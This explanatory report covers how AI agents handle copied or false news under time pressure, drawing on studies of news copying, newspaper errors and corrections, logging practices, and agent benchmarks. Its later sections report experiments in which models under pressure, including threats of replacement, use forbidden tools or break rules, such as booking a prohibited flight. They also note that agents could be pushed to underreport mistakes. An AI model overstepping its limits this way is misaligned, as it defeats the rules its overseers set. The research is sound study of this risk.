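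In a revised version, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2018) call the distortions small and quickly corrected. They also found that the scores influenced trading most when the news came from company press releases, which are easier for a program to interpret. According to CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics*, they concluded that the market was "quite resilient" to such errors.

That conclusion may not carry over to false reports. RavenPack misjudged the relevance of articles, and anyone who opened one could see the mistake within half a minute. A reader who opened Reuters' tariff story would have found the same false claim. The quick recovery also seems to have depended on slower traders who read the article themselves and traded against the programs. If AI agents replace many of those traders and misread an article in the same way, the correction could take longer.

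### What AI trading agents add

There is little published evidence so far on how copies affect AI trading agents. Xia, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 studies up to September 2026 in *Agentic Trading*, including 80 that tested a system's trading decisions in a simulation, on past data or in a live market. The main unsolved problems they list include delay and errors that cascade from one invented fact. Only 47 of the 80 studies explained how and when the system's orders would be carried out. For the other 33, a reader can't tell whether an agent would have bought before or after a correction arrived.

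The public accounts of April 2025 also do not identify AI agents among the buyers. NBC News mentions that many investors use software that searches text for signals to buy or sell, but that description also fits much older and simpler programs.

In the best recent experiment, by Wang and Saxena, OpenAI's Luna usually kept its shares because the news needed confirmation. A cautious model like this may be the most easily misled by copies. The DeepSeek model sold on one unsourced headline, so copies would have made no difference to it. Luna was waiting for a second report, and on 7 April 2025 it would have had CNBC's within minutes and Reuters' soon afterwards. The simulated market had only one headline, so the experiment doesn't show whether Luna would have recognized those reports as copies.

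Many trading systems also divide the work between several agents, which can create copies inside the system. One agent may summarize the news while another measures the mood on social media. If both start from the same false headline, the agent that makes the trades receives two reports that agree. An agent with a memory could also store five versions of a story in the morning and treat them as five pieces of evidence when it retrieves them in the afternoon.

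### How much news outlets copy

The more often outlets copy, the more suspicious an agent should be of a second report. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud measured copying in France in *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2017). They collected 2.5 million items that 86 news outlets published online in 2013, along with Reuters' reports in French, and used software to group about a third of them into some 25,000 stories. On average, 15 outlets covered each story.

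In half of cases, a second outlet published the story within 22 minutes of the first. In a quarter it did so within just over four minutes, and in a tenth in under six seconds, too little time for a journalist to confirm anything. Some websites posted material from Agence France-Presse automatically, which explains many of the fastest cases.

The researchers then looked for passages that matched an earlier article on the same story. Only 32.6% of the text was original, and 72.8% of the articles contained at least some text from another outlet. Articles published faster contained more copying. In the fastest 5%, about 26% of an article's text was original on average, compared with about 40% in the slowest.

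Excluding text from the news agencies, only 3.4% of articles named the competitor they had copied. An agent that relied on phrases such as "according to CNBC" to find copies would miss most of them.

These figures are a rough guide to how often a second report lacks independent confirmation. A newspaper that copies an agency's paragraphs may still telephone the police, which makes its article partly independent. But the software found only exact matches, so it missed any outlet that rewrote a story in its own words, and the data come from one country in 2013. Even so, an agent with L at 600 can tolerate only a 30% chance that its second report is a copy, and it would be rash to assume the chance is that low without checking.

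### Tests that software can run

An agent can look for copies much as the French researchers did. It can start by tracing a claim to its earliest appearance: it collects every version it can find, notes when each appeared and what source it names, and follows those sources back. Reports that lead to the same origin count as one.

An agent that read the tariff headline at 10:21 might have started with a probability of 20%. If it counted the posts on X, CNBC and Reuters as three independent checks, each as good as those in the example, its estimate would rise to 99.5%. If it noticed that Reuters cited CNBC and that CNBC's banner matched the posts, it would count only one check and reach 70%. Even that is too high, because the reports trace back to a small account that named no source, which hardly counts as a check.

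Timestamps can also rule out a supposed source. A Reuters headline from 10:20 can't be the source of a post from 10:11. But a date on a web page may be wrong, as Google's was in 2008, so the agent should also compare the figures in an article with current ones. The earliest public version may not be the origin either. If trading desks were passing the headline around at 10:09, a web search would not have found those messages. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation at the University of Washington, told NPR that verification is slow partly because a claim's origin is hard to find.

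Comparing the wording is faster. Cagé and colleagues' software broke each article into overlapping strings of five words and looked for the same strings in earlier articles. It counted a match as copying only if the shared passage was at least 100 characters long. That minimum suits full articles but is too strict for alerts, since the whole tariff headline on X had only 86 characters. With a lower limit the method would have worked well, since nine of the headline's ten five-word strings also appear in Benzinga's version, which started with Hassett's job title.

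Reports can share wording and still be reliable. Two reporters who accurately quote the same court ruling will share whole sentences, and one genuine ruling is all the evidence an agent needs. Shared mistakes are more revealing than shared wording. Hassett's answer about the pause did not mention China, so every report that he made an exception for China probably came from the same false headline. Shared mistakes may become the more useful test as outlets use language models to rewrite stories, because a model can reword an entire report without correcting its errors.

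Price moves and popularity can be mistaken for independent confirmation because neither looks like a copy. An agent should give a price move almost no weight as evidence for a report that traders may already have seen. It can give the move more weight if it has good reason to think the price changed before the claim was circulating, though the two-minute gap on 7 April shows how misleading such timing can be. View counts, reposts and lists of popular stories measure how many people have looked at a claim. In 2008 the *Sun-Sentinel*'s list of most viewed stories helped bring an old article back into circulation. Verification badges on X are no better as evidence, since the accounts that spread the tariff headline had paid for theirs.

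These tests can find a connection between two reports, but they can't prove that the reports are independent. The false armistice report of 1918 spread between offices in Paris by telephone, so comparing the written messages might not have revealed their common origin. Someone who wants to deceive an agent can also post ten differently worded versions of a story from ten accounts. Before taking an action that would do great harm if a report were false, an agent should therefore look for the thing the report describes, such as the recording of Hassett's interview or the bankruptcy court's own record of a filing.

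## What counts of errors and corrections show

An agent needs some idea of how often reports are false before it can decide how much to check them. Media researchers have counted errors in newspapers since the 1930s, and many newsrooms publish their corrections, but these records are less useful than they look for estimating that rate or for showing whether journalists make more mistakes when they hurry. An agent's owner could easily keep records with the same faults.

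### Errors in newspaper stories

Most of the counts use a method that Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota introduced in 1936. He cut 1,000 stories out of three Minneapolis newspapers and mailed them to people named in the stories, asking what was wrong. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon published the largest study of this kind in 2005, using replies about 3,287 stories from 14 American dailies. According to Jonathan Stray's online essay on news accuracy, people found some kind of error in 61% of the stories and a plain factual error, such as a wrong name or number, in 48%. The other complaints were about things like emphasis and missing information.

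Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, repeated the survey in 2008 with five regional newspapers in each country.

| | Stories sent out | Replies | Stories with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,800 | 3,287 (68%) | 48% |
| Switzerland | 1,000 | 504 (50%) | 60% |
| Italy | 1,000 | 154 (15%) | 52% |

The Italian figure is only a rough indication because so few Italians replied. The Swiss may simply have reported less serious mistakes. They rated their factual errors 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), compared with 2.8 in the United States.

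These figures are out of date. They describe printed newspapers, the latest from 2008, and the samples left out wire service stories. An agent also can't use them to estimate how likely a report is to be false. It mostly needs to know how often the central claim is false, which the surveys did not measure separately. Misquotations and wrong headlines were the most common factual errors, and a story about a merger can misquote the chairman and still be right about the merger.

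Porlezza and colleagues describe two German studies of situations closer to an agent's. One, from 1999, found that around 90% of the news from agencies was correct, but that newspapers repeated the errors in the rest. The other, from 2002, found that agencies generally handled press releases accurately, and that most of the factual errors were already in the releases. Checking an alert against its press release would not catch those errors.

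The count also depends on who judges the errors. Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, surveyed people named in 270 stories from two newspapers in San Jose, California, and then showed their complaints to the 47 reporters responsible. The people named found errors in 47% of the stories. The reporters disputed 78% of the 200 complaints about their text and accepted the other 44 or so, so by their count at most one story in six contained an error. Reporters over 35 accepted 40% of the complaints against them, while younger reporters accepted only 14%. Tillinghast took this as a sign that there were more errors than reporters would admit.

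### How few errors newspapers correct

Maier also checked how often newspapers corrected the mistakes that people found, and Slate described the results in 2007. In ten American dailies, people named in the stories found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The papers published corrections for 23 of those stories, or just under 2%, and no paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

*Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting* (Maier, 2009) gives a slightly different figure of 97% uncorrected, which seems to cover only the factual errors that somebody reported to the ten papers. According to Maier's full article in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, only about one person in ten had told the newspaper about a mistake. Those people complained about 130 stories, and the papers corrected four. A complaint therefore raised the chance of a correction from about 2% to 3%,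 a difference that could easily be luck.

Some of this neglect was reasonable. Many people thought the mistake too small to mention, and an editor might agree. Others expected a complaint to achieve nothing or to provoke the newspaper. But Maier cites surveys in which most American editors and reporters said a correction "always" follows a detected error, so newsrooms were wrong about their own record.

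In *An empirical cross-sectional analysis of the corrections*, Haslam, Harshman and Prasad (2024) found 576 corrections to 486 *New York Times* articles about the pandemic. The median correction came one day after publication, and the slowest came after 91 days. Of the 245 corrections about the disease itself, 55% fixed statements that overstated how bad the situation was, and 24% fixed statements that understated it.

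The one-day median covers only errors that the *Times* corrected. If a newspaper corrects 2% of its flawed stories, most flawed stories are never corrected, however quickly the paper corrects the others. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the *Times* usually handles larger failings, such as a misleading overall impression, with an editor's note, which can take days or months to appear. Even a correction published within a day would come too late for a trading agent that sold its shares within minutes.

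### Whether haste causes errors

In the surveys by Porlezza and colleagues, the most common explanation for errors in newspaper stories, at about 26%, was that the reporter hadn't understood the subject. People blamed deadline pressure for errors in 23% of the flawed Swiss stories and 19% of the American ones, and pressure to beat a rival in about 7% in both countries. The respondents weren't in the newsroom, so they were guessing at the causes.

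The San Jose reporters were better placed to know, but their answers depended on whose mistakes they were explaining. Asked about errors in general, 81% said that a lack of time for background research was a likely cause. Only three of the nine editors agreed. When the reporters explained errors they had admitted making, they most often blamed their own carelessness. Poynter (2016), a journalism training institute, warns that a journalist who says "I was rushed" is describing one incident and may overlook the wider causes.

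Tillinghast also tested the effect of deadlines directly. The two San Jose papers shared a newsroom, but one came out in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Reporters on the afternoon paper had less than two hours' notice of 72% of their assignments, compared with 17% on the morning paper. They had less than an hour to write 86% of their stories, compared with 16% for the morning reporters. Even so, the error rate didn't vary appreciably with deadline pressure.

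This result doesn't rule out haste as a cause of errors, because the hurried reporters covered different subjects. They wrote more stories on education, transport and other specialist subjects, where people found errors in 32% of stories, and fewer on local government, where people found errors in 58%. If each subject had its average error rate, about 46% of the afternoon paper's stories and 51% of the morning paper's would have contained errors. If the two papers actually had equal error rates, haste could have added five or six percentage points to the afternoon paper's rate, offsetting the advantage of its easier subjects. Tillinghast suspected an indirect effect of this kind, but the comparison of subjects included only 41 stories by the afternoon paper's own reporters, far too few to detect it.

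Older studies compared news stories that reporters had different amounts of time to prepare. Fred Berry's 1967 survey of three Californian papers found that more time reduced factual errors but increased errors of emphasis and interpretation. Stories about unexpected events, such as crimes and disasters, were less accurate than others. But disasters are confusing as well as sudden, so errors in covering them may not come from haste.

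Weekly newspapers have more time than dailies. A 1965 survey of Oklahoma weeklies found errors in 41% of stories, the lowest share in the eight studies that Stray lists. But the survey had only 143 replies, so its margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, a range that includes Charnley's figure of 46% for the Minneapolis dailies. People in small towns are also more likely to know the reporter, and another early study found that people are less harsh on reporters they know.

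Brautović, Buratović Maštrapa and John (2020), in *Accuracy in Online Media*, tracked a false story from February 2019 across 107 websites. Of these, 74 wrongly reported that a £13.49 whisky from the supermarket Lidl was the best in the world, when it had only won its category in the first round of a competition. Twenty-eight of the 74 later corrected the error. The researchers concluded that the main cause was journalists copying other outlets instead of asking the organizers, and that speed played only a minor role, since the story wasn't urgent and most of the errors appeared after the first day.

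But an article's date doesn't show how long anybody worked on it, since a journalist may spend five minutes on a story that is three days old. Haste may also explain the copying, since Cagé and colleagues found more copied text in French articles that came out sooner. Later whisky stories were more often right. None of the nine on the first day was right, compared with 2 of the 25 new ones on the second day and 15 of the 41 on the third. By the third day, however, *Forbes* and a Belgian site had exposed the mistake, so the later journalists had better information as well as more time.

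Comparisons of online and print journalism have a similar gap. Nieman Reports describes John Russial's survey of 155 American newspapers, in which only half always had a copy editor check stories before posting them online. A quarter of the larger papers never did. Stories got less checking in the faster medium, but the survey didn't measure how many errors resulted.

None of these newspaper studies randomly gave some journalists less time than others and compared the results, so we can't estimate from them how many errors haste causes. It almost certainly causes some, since nobody can complete a one-minute check in ten seconds.

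### Why a more accurate outlet can publish more corrections

The number of corrections an outlet publishes depends on how many stories it produces, how many contain errors, how many of those errors someone notices, and how many of the noticed errors it is willing to correct. In this example, Outlet A is much more accurate than Outlet B.

| In one month | Outlet A | Outlet B |
|---|---|---|
| Stories published | 1,000 | 1,000 |
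| Stories with an error | 100 | 400 |
| Flawed stories that somebody notices | 60 | 40 |
| Corrections published | 54 | 20 |
| Flawed stories left uncorrected | 46 | 380 |

Outlet B makes four times as many mistakes and publishes fewer than half as many corrections. If it doubled its output at the same accuracy, it would publish 40 corrections.

Real counts have changed for the same reasons. After NPR adopted a stricter corrections policy in 2008, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years, according to Nieman Reports. That more than twentyfold increase in the monthly rate was too large and sudden to be explained by declining accuracy. The *New York Times* published an average of one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate attributes the increase to the paper having started to invite complaints by email and a free telephone line. The *Guardian*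 published 2,604 corrections in the year to March 2015, but its readers' editor said the figure did not accurately reflect the number of errors, according to iMediaEthics' *30,000 complaints to Guardian in 12 months, 2,604 corrections*.

Newsrooms also have a reason to publish few corrections. Gillmor (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, accepts that a correction may damage an outlet's credibility in the short term but argues that journalists should take that risk. An owner who ranked AI agents by how many mistakes they reported would create a similar incentive to report fewer, because the most candid agent would look the worst.

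Corrections also leave out almost all missed and late actions, since an editor who holds a true alert for an hour has nothing to correct. In a rare exception cited by Poynter, the *Lexington Herald-Leader*, a Kentucky newspaper, published a clarification in 2004 regretting that it had neglected to cover the civil rights movement. An agent judged only by its false alarms could get a perfect score by never acting.

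### Corrections that never reach the copies

A news agency's correction is useful only if it reaches the people who have the original story. Poynter (2018) counted 149 corrections on the Associated Press's website between 20 January and 19 February 2018. AP was publishing about 2,000 stories a day, so it corrected roughly one in 400. More than half of the uncorrected originals were still online elsewhere, including on the sites of CBS News and the *Chicago Tribune*.

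The cause is mostly technical. Subscribers paste AP stories into their own publishing systems, so when AP changes a story, each copy stays the same until someone at that outlet edits it. In July 2017 AP reported that attackers had beaten a Ukrainian journalist, Volodymyr Volovodyuk, to death. He had survived, and AP corrected the story six days later, but the original remained on the sites of ABC News, Fox News and the *Seattle Times*. John Daniszewski, AP's standards editor, said that AP must issue corrections promptly and that subscribers are responsible for passing them on. AP's correction about the missile in Poland in 2022 also depended on subscribers to update their copies.

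Poynter suggested putting a small piece of code in each story that would check a central server and add a notice if the agency had changed the original. Another option was for subscribers to embed the agency's own page, as they would a video, so that every copy would change at once, but then they couldn't edit the story. Neither method would help in print.

The whisky story shows what happens without such a system. The sites that corrected it took an average of 13 hours and 21 minutes to do so. In 22 of the 28 corrections, the site said only that the page had been updated. *The Independent* fixed its article, but at least three sites that had relied on it did not fix theirs. Two months later, 46 of the stories were still wrong. Brautović and colleagues also found that 90 of the 107 sites gave readers no way to report an error.

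News Co/Lab's *Correction* (2020) points out that correcting a page mainly helps people who haven't read it yet. An agent that saved the first version in its memory is like a reader who never goes back to the page. False claims can also return after their original source has been corrected. *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, calls these "zombie" claims and gives the example of people confusing the number of cases on the health service's waiting list with the number of patients.

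An agent should therefore look for a correction where the story originated, not on the site where it found the copy. If it read the story some time ago, it should check again just before acting.

### Mistakes in AI-written news

Public records from 2025 and 2026 often list individual mistakes without estimating how common they are. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) is one such list, covering news organizations that use AI. In one case, the *New York Times* presented an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him.

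In several other cases, the supposed journalist was fake. The *Mississippi Free Press* ran an AI-written column by an invented author and became suspicious only when the invoice carried a different name. A year earlier, *Wired* had accepted work from a fake freelance writer and also discovered the deception through a payment record. Editors at other outlets caught fake journalists before publishing any of their work.

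The list also includes rule violations that may not have involved factual errors. The Australian site *Crikey*, for example, removed a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT for editing, against the site's policy. Because the list contains only discovered cases, it can't show how often AI-written news is wrong or what share of the mistakes editors catch. Bloomberg does give a rate, 99% for its AI summaries, but a summary could meet Bloomberg's standards and still contain a small mistake.

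AI can also make it harder to learn from a mistake. A 2024 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that newsrooms know too little about how generative AI works to investigate its failures properly. A newsroom can ask a reporter where a quotation came from, and the reporter may remember. If an AI model supplied the quotation and the newsroom kept no record of the model's input and output, there may be no way to find out.

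### What an agent's operator should log

Newspaper corrections rarely contain enough information to prevent the next mistake. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*, newspapers said when the error happened in only 30% of the corrections researchers studied, how it happened in very few, and what they would do about it in almost none. An agent's operator can record much more, because software can save most of the details automatically.

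| What to log | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every report the agent receives, including those it ignores | Complaints and corrections rarely reveal missed actions |
| When the report arrived, when each check finished and when the agent acted | The operator can see whether hurried decisions are worse |
| The exact claim, the page it came from and the earliest version found | A later correction can be matched to the right decision |
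| The agent's probability that the report was true, and the result of each check | The operator can test whether the agent is well calibrated |
| Whether the report proved true, who found out and when | Errors found by an audit can be counted separately from those found through complaints |
| Everyone who received the agent's output | A correction can reach all of them |
| The version of the model and the instructions it was given | A change in the error rate can be traced to a change in the software |

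The fifth row requires looking for errors that nobody has complained about. Stray proposed that newsrooms do this by checking a random sample of their stories every month and comparing the estimated number of errors with the number they corrected. For a newsroom that checks 60 stories out of 1,000, Stray puts the margin of error at about 10 percentage points. The standard formula gives 12 if about half the stories contain an error.

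A random sample of 60 actions is too small when mistakes are rare. If 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, a sample of that size has a 55% chance of containing no mistakes. The operator would need to check about 300 actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It makes sense to check a larger share of the actions that could do the most harm, and to adjust for this when estimating the overall error rate. The sample should also include reports the agent ignored. Whoever checks it should use the original evidence, because the agent's log may contain the same mistake.

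An operator could also run the experiment that is missing from the newspaper research. For low-stakes reports, the software could randomly give the agent either five seconds or a minute to make each decision. If the true error rates were 2% and 1%, about 2,300 decisions in each group would give the operator an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agent that makes thousands of small decisions a day could reach that number within days, although the result might not apply to rarer and more important decisions.

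## How AI agents behave when time is short

Most tests of AI agents pause the simulated shop, game or office while the model is thinking, so a slow model scores the same as a fast one that makes the same decisions. In real work, prices keep changing and intruders keep moving while the model thinks. A few recent tests count thinking time and show how much an agent can lose through delay alone. Other experiments put agents under pressure, including deadlines, to see whether they still follow their rules.

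### Tests that count thinking time

In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a shooting game in which AI models control the characters. On one level, a single character collects coins while gun turrets fire at it. On the others, four characters cooperate, fight one another or form two teams. Each model receives a picture of the screen and a text description of the game and replies with a movement, a turn or a shot.

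The researchers ran the game in three ways. In the first, the game waited for every model to answer. In the second, it advanced one step every 250 milliseconds, about as fast as a person can react to a simple signal. In the third, it advanced one step every 40 milliseconds, a common rate for controlling robots. If a model hadn't answered by the next step, its character stood still. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro typically took 3.2 seconds to answer, so its character could act in only about one step in 13 at the slower rate and one in 81 at the faster rate.

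Gemini hit its target with 82% of its shots when the game waited for it to act, 61% when the game ran in steps of 250 milliseconds, and 23% with steps of 40 milliseconds. Turrets that locked onto Gemini's character hit it 31% of the time when the game waited and 89% of the time with 40-millisecond steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that a slow model may fire after the target has moved and dodge after the shot has landed.

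The table shows scores between 0 and 1 on the level with a single character.

| Player | Typical response time | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.1 s | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
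| Rule-based program | Almost none | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Gemini was by far the best player when the game waited for each response, but at 250 milliseconds the weaker Qwen 3.5 27B beat it. Speed alone was not enough, since the smaller Qwen model answered twice as fast and scored almost nothing. The researchers' simple program, which used no language model, beat every model at both speeds.

Part of Gemini's delay came from the network, because the researchers reached Gemini and GPT-5.4 over the internet but ran the open models on their own hardware. But they also switched off extended reasoning, which would have slowed all the models further.

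In a contest, an agent's delay matters mainly in comparison with its rivals' delay. On the level where four characters fight until one is left, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.54 when the game waited to 0.33 at the fastest setting. Qwen 3.5 9B's score rose slightly, from 0.09 to 0.12, probably because its opponents played worse. Gemini's score fell from 0.82 to 0.54, but it still came first. It never played the larger Qwen model in that tournament, so the result doesn't show whether a strong, slow model would beat a fairly good, fast one.

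Wang and colleagues also gave two of the models a memory and let them reason in several steps before acting. Gemini's typical response time rose from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. On the cooperative level, the additions improved Gemini's play when the game waited for it, made little difference at 250 milliseconds, and made its play worse at 40 milliseconds. For the small Qwen model, the same additions took less than a tenth of a second and raised its score at 250 milliseconds from 0.00 to 0.05. When one model controlled all four characters, they coordinated better, but the model took longer to answer, and the benefit nearly disappeared at the fastest setting.

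*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a simulated rescue where thinking takes up time. The agent tries to collect valuable objects before fire, flood or wind ruins them. A damaged object loses half its value and a destroyed one loses all. The simulation runs at 30 frames per second, and after each decision the researchers advance it by the frames that would have passed while the model was thinking. GPT-5 took about four seconds per decision, so the fire spread for about 120 frames while the agent stood still.

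The next table gives the share of the objects' total value that each agent rescued, averaged over the three hazards.

| Agent | Seconds per decision | Actions per run with the clock running | Value rescued, clock stopped | Value rescued, clock running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 | 11 | 37% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 9 | 48% | 21% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 9.8 | 5 | 46% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 | 4 | 49% | 7% |
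| Rule-based program | 0.0 | 26 | 19% | 19% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet rescued the most with the clock stopped and the least with it running. With the clock running, GPT-3.5 did slightly better than GPT-5, which is years newer. That gap could be luck, because the researchers used only 25 test scenes for each hazard, but the fall from 49% to 7% is far too large to be luck. A slow model isn't necessarily a capable one. The slowest in the study was Llama 2 7B, a small, old model that took 14 seconds per decision and rescued 3%.

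A slow model makes fewer decisions and bases each one on older information. In one run, Claude 4.6 Sonnet took 5 actions while the rule-based program took 26. Because the information is older, the object the agent sets out to rescue may already be burning. A stronger model does better overall only if its decisions are good enough to make up for both disadvantages. Zheng and colleagues got the best result, 44%, from a design that acts at once on a stored plan while a model reviews the plan in the background.

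The same reasoning applies to checks on a report. The one-minute check in the earlier example passes 95% of true reports and 10% of false ones. Suppose a weaker model takes ten seconds and passes 90% of true reports and 20% of false ones. The gain shrinks at the same rate as before, and the report is 80% likely to be true.

| Loss from acting on a false report (L) | Value of the ten-second check | Value of the one-minute check |
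|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.16 | 5.68 |
| 44 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| 100 | 2.96 | 4.08 |

The faster model is the better choice when L is below 44, and the stronger model is better above that.

L is small in both the shooting game and the rescue. A missed shot wastes some ammunition and a moment, and a trip to save a hairbrush wastes a few seconds. The tests measure the harm from delay well but barely measure the harm from a hasty mistake, so they are a poor guide for choosing a model to approve payments. The delays they test also last only seconds. Three seconds can decide a gunfight but hardly matter to a trading agent that makes one decision every four minutes.

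### What pressure does to rule-keeping

An agent that is running out of time may also break its rules. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested this with 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources. In each scenario, the agent has a task and two simulated tools meant to complete it. One tool is safe, while the instructions forbid the other and explain what harm it would do. One forbidden tool, for example, lets the agent read a system's logs by giving it higher access rights than it should have.

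The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault lies in another part of the system, so there is nothing for it to fix. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. If it gives up or doesn't use the forbidden tool within 12 turns, it receives a message that adds pressure, and a new round begins. There are up to 12 of these messages, each stronger than the last, from senders ranging from an automated system to top executives.

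The researchers used six kinds of pressure, including time, money and the threat of replacing the agent. For time pressure, they defined scales on which the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour and the damage from delay grows from under 5% of the organization's operations to over 95%. On another scale, monitoring of the agent's progress increases from once a month to once a second.

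The table shows how often some of the 12 models used the forbidden tool.

| Model | Without pressure | With up to 12 pressure messages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% |

All six kinds of pressure raised the rate. These figures pool them, so they don't show the effect of a deadline alone. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave better.

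Some of the increase may come from giving the agents more chances to use the forbidden tool. The figure without pressure covers one round, while the figure with pressure counts any use across up to 13 rounds. If GPT-4o had the same 4.7% chance of using the tool in each of 13 rounds, it would use it at least once in about 46% of scenarios, almost exactly the measured rate. The same calculation gives only 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half the measured rate, so that model's behavior did change as the rounds went on. A cleaner comparison would send some agents 12 neutral reminders instead of 12 increasingly urgent ones.

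More than 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a pressure message, and the pressure often came up in its explanations, which is further evidence that the messages mattered. Across the models, the most common explanation was that the task had to get done. Some models gave the reason that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that the models knew the rule but failed to follow it. When asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models correctly answered "no" over 99% of the time. But they used the forbidden tools more often when the researchers gave those tools harmless names and left the warnings unchanged. The average rate of use under pressure rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Skipping a check rarely involves a tool with an alarming name. An agent probably publishes an unconfirmed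 alert with the same "publish" command it uses for a confirmed one.

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) tested agents in four settings, including trip planning, website use and a medical scenario, where rules conflicted with goals. In one case, a traveler urgently needs to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, but the rules forbid flying. The agent searches for trains and finds that the fastest arrives five hours late. After several more attempts, it decides that the traveler's arrival matters more than the rule and books a flight as an exception. Some tasks have no permitted solution, and the right response to those is to refuse and explain why.

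The next table shows the share of rule checks each agent passed and the share of tasks in which it succeeded. An agent succeeded if it reached the goal, even by breaking a rule, or gave a justified refusal when the task was impossible.

| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
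| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

Jiang and Tang explain the decline by saying that agents break rules to get results. GPT-4o fits this explanation well, because it broke more rules and succeeded more often. Llama's success rate also rose slightly, but the other three models broke more rules and succeeded less often, so breaking rules did not improve their results overall.

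Jiang and Tang also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because capable models construct arguments for breaking a rule while small models mostly forget it. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how elaborately a model justified itself, GPT-4o scored 4.6 and Qwen3 8B scored 1.6. But GPT-4o was also the judge, and they acknowledge that a judge may favor reasoning like its own. Rule-following fell most under pressure in the two strongest models, but it started much higher. Even under high pressure, each followed more of the rules than any of the three weaker models did under low pressure.

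Asking GPT-4o to review its own plan before acting did not help. The share of rules it kept still fell from 70.9% to 52.9% under pressure. The review added no new information, and the model did it under the same pressure. Hiding the signs of urgency from the part of the system that makes the plan helped more, particularly for Gemini, which kept 55.8% of the rules under high pressure instead of 46.8%.

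This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of deadlines either, because its tasks combine urgency with blocked routes and other obstacles. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, agents followed fewer rules when a task took more than 50 steps or their tools were unreliable, even without added urgency. The closest the paper comes to isolating urgency is a single case, a version of the Tokyo task without the urgent language, in which the agent met the same obstacle but refused to book the flight.

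### Breaking a rule and skipping a check

Both experiments measure rule-breaking, but not how often an agent acts on a report without checking whether it is true. In their list of the sources of pressure, Jiang and Tang say that if a time limit leaves too little time for all the required verification, the agent must either fail at its task or skip some of the checks. Their results don't report such cases separately.

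The findings are most relevant to an agent whose instructions require confirmation before it acts. Skipping the check would break a rule, and these experiments give the agent's owner reason to doubt that it would follow a written rule as a deadline approached. The comparison is imperfect because the forbidden tools in *PropensityBench* come with a warning of serious harm, and an agent might skip a routine check more readily than it would use such a tool.

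Without such a rule, skipping a check may be the right decision. In the earlier example with L at 20, the first check is worthwhile only if at least 5.8 of the original gain of 10 remains when it finishes. If only 5 would remain, the agent should act at once, and a test that counted this as a failure would be wrong. At L = 600, the agent should not act with fewer than two checks, so if it has no time for the second, it should let the opportunity go.

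A direct test of how agents check information under time pressure would vary both the deadline and the harm from a mistake. It could give an agent a mixture of true and false reports, a search tool that takes a known time, and a stated loss for acting on a false report. Doing fewer checks under a short deadline would not be a fault in itself, but it would be worrying if the agent dropped its checks just as readily when the stated loss was 600 as when it was 20. The test would also need some cases in which no useful check can finish in time, to see whether the agent can refrain from acting on a report.

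### When the news is newer than the model

Breaking news is also difficult for a language model because its training data ends at some date, and it has no information about later events unless it searches. A true report of a surprising event, such as the sudden fall of a government, may contradict what the model has learned about that country. The model may then reject the report as false or treat it as fiction.

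In the earlier calculation, the model would start with far too low a probability. Suppose it gives a true report a 2% chance, and each check that the report passes multiplies the odds by 9.5. The probability rises to 16% after one check, 65% after two and 95% after three. With L at 20, the agent would act only after the third check. An agent that started at 80% could act after the first. If each check takes a minute and reduces the gain by 2, the outdated model earns 4 from the true report, while the agent that started at 80% earns 8.

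Searching the web can correct a model's outdated memory, but in the first minutes after an event there may be little to find, and some of it may be wrong. An owner could tell the agent to believe its search results whenever they conflict with its memory. The agent would then accept true news sooner, but a widely copied hoax, such as the tariff headline of April 2025, would also fool it more easily. A more useful instruction would tell the agent to treat its memory as good evidence about what was true before its training ended, such as who held an office at the time, but as weak evidence about later events, such as whether that person resigned this morning.

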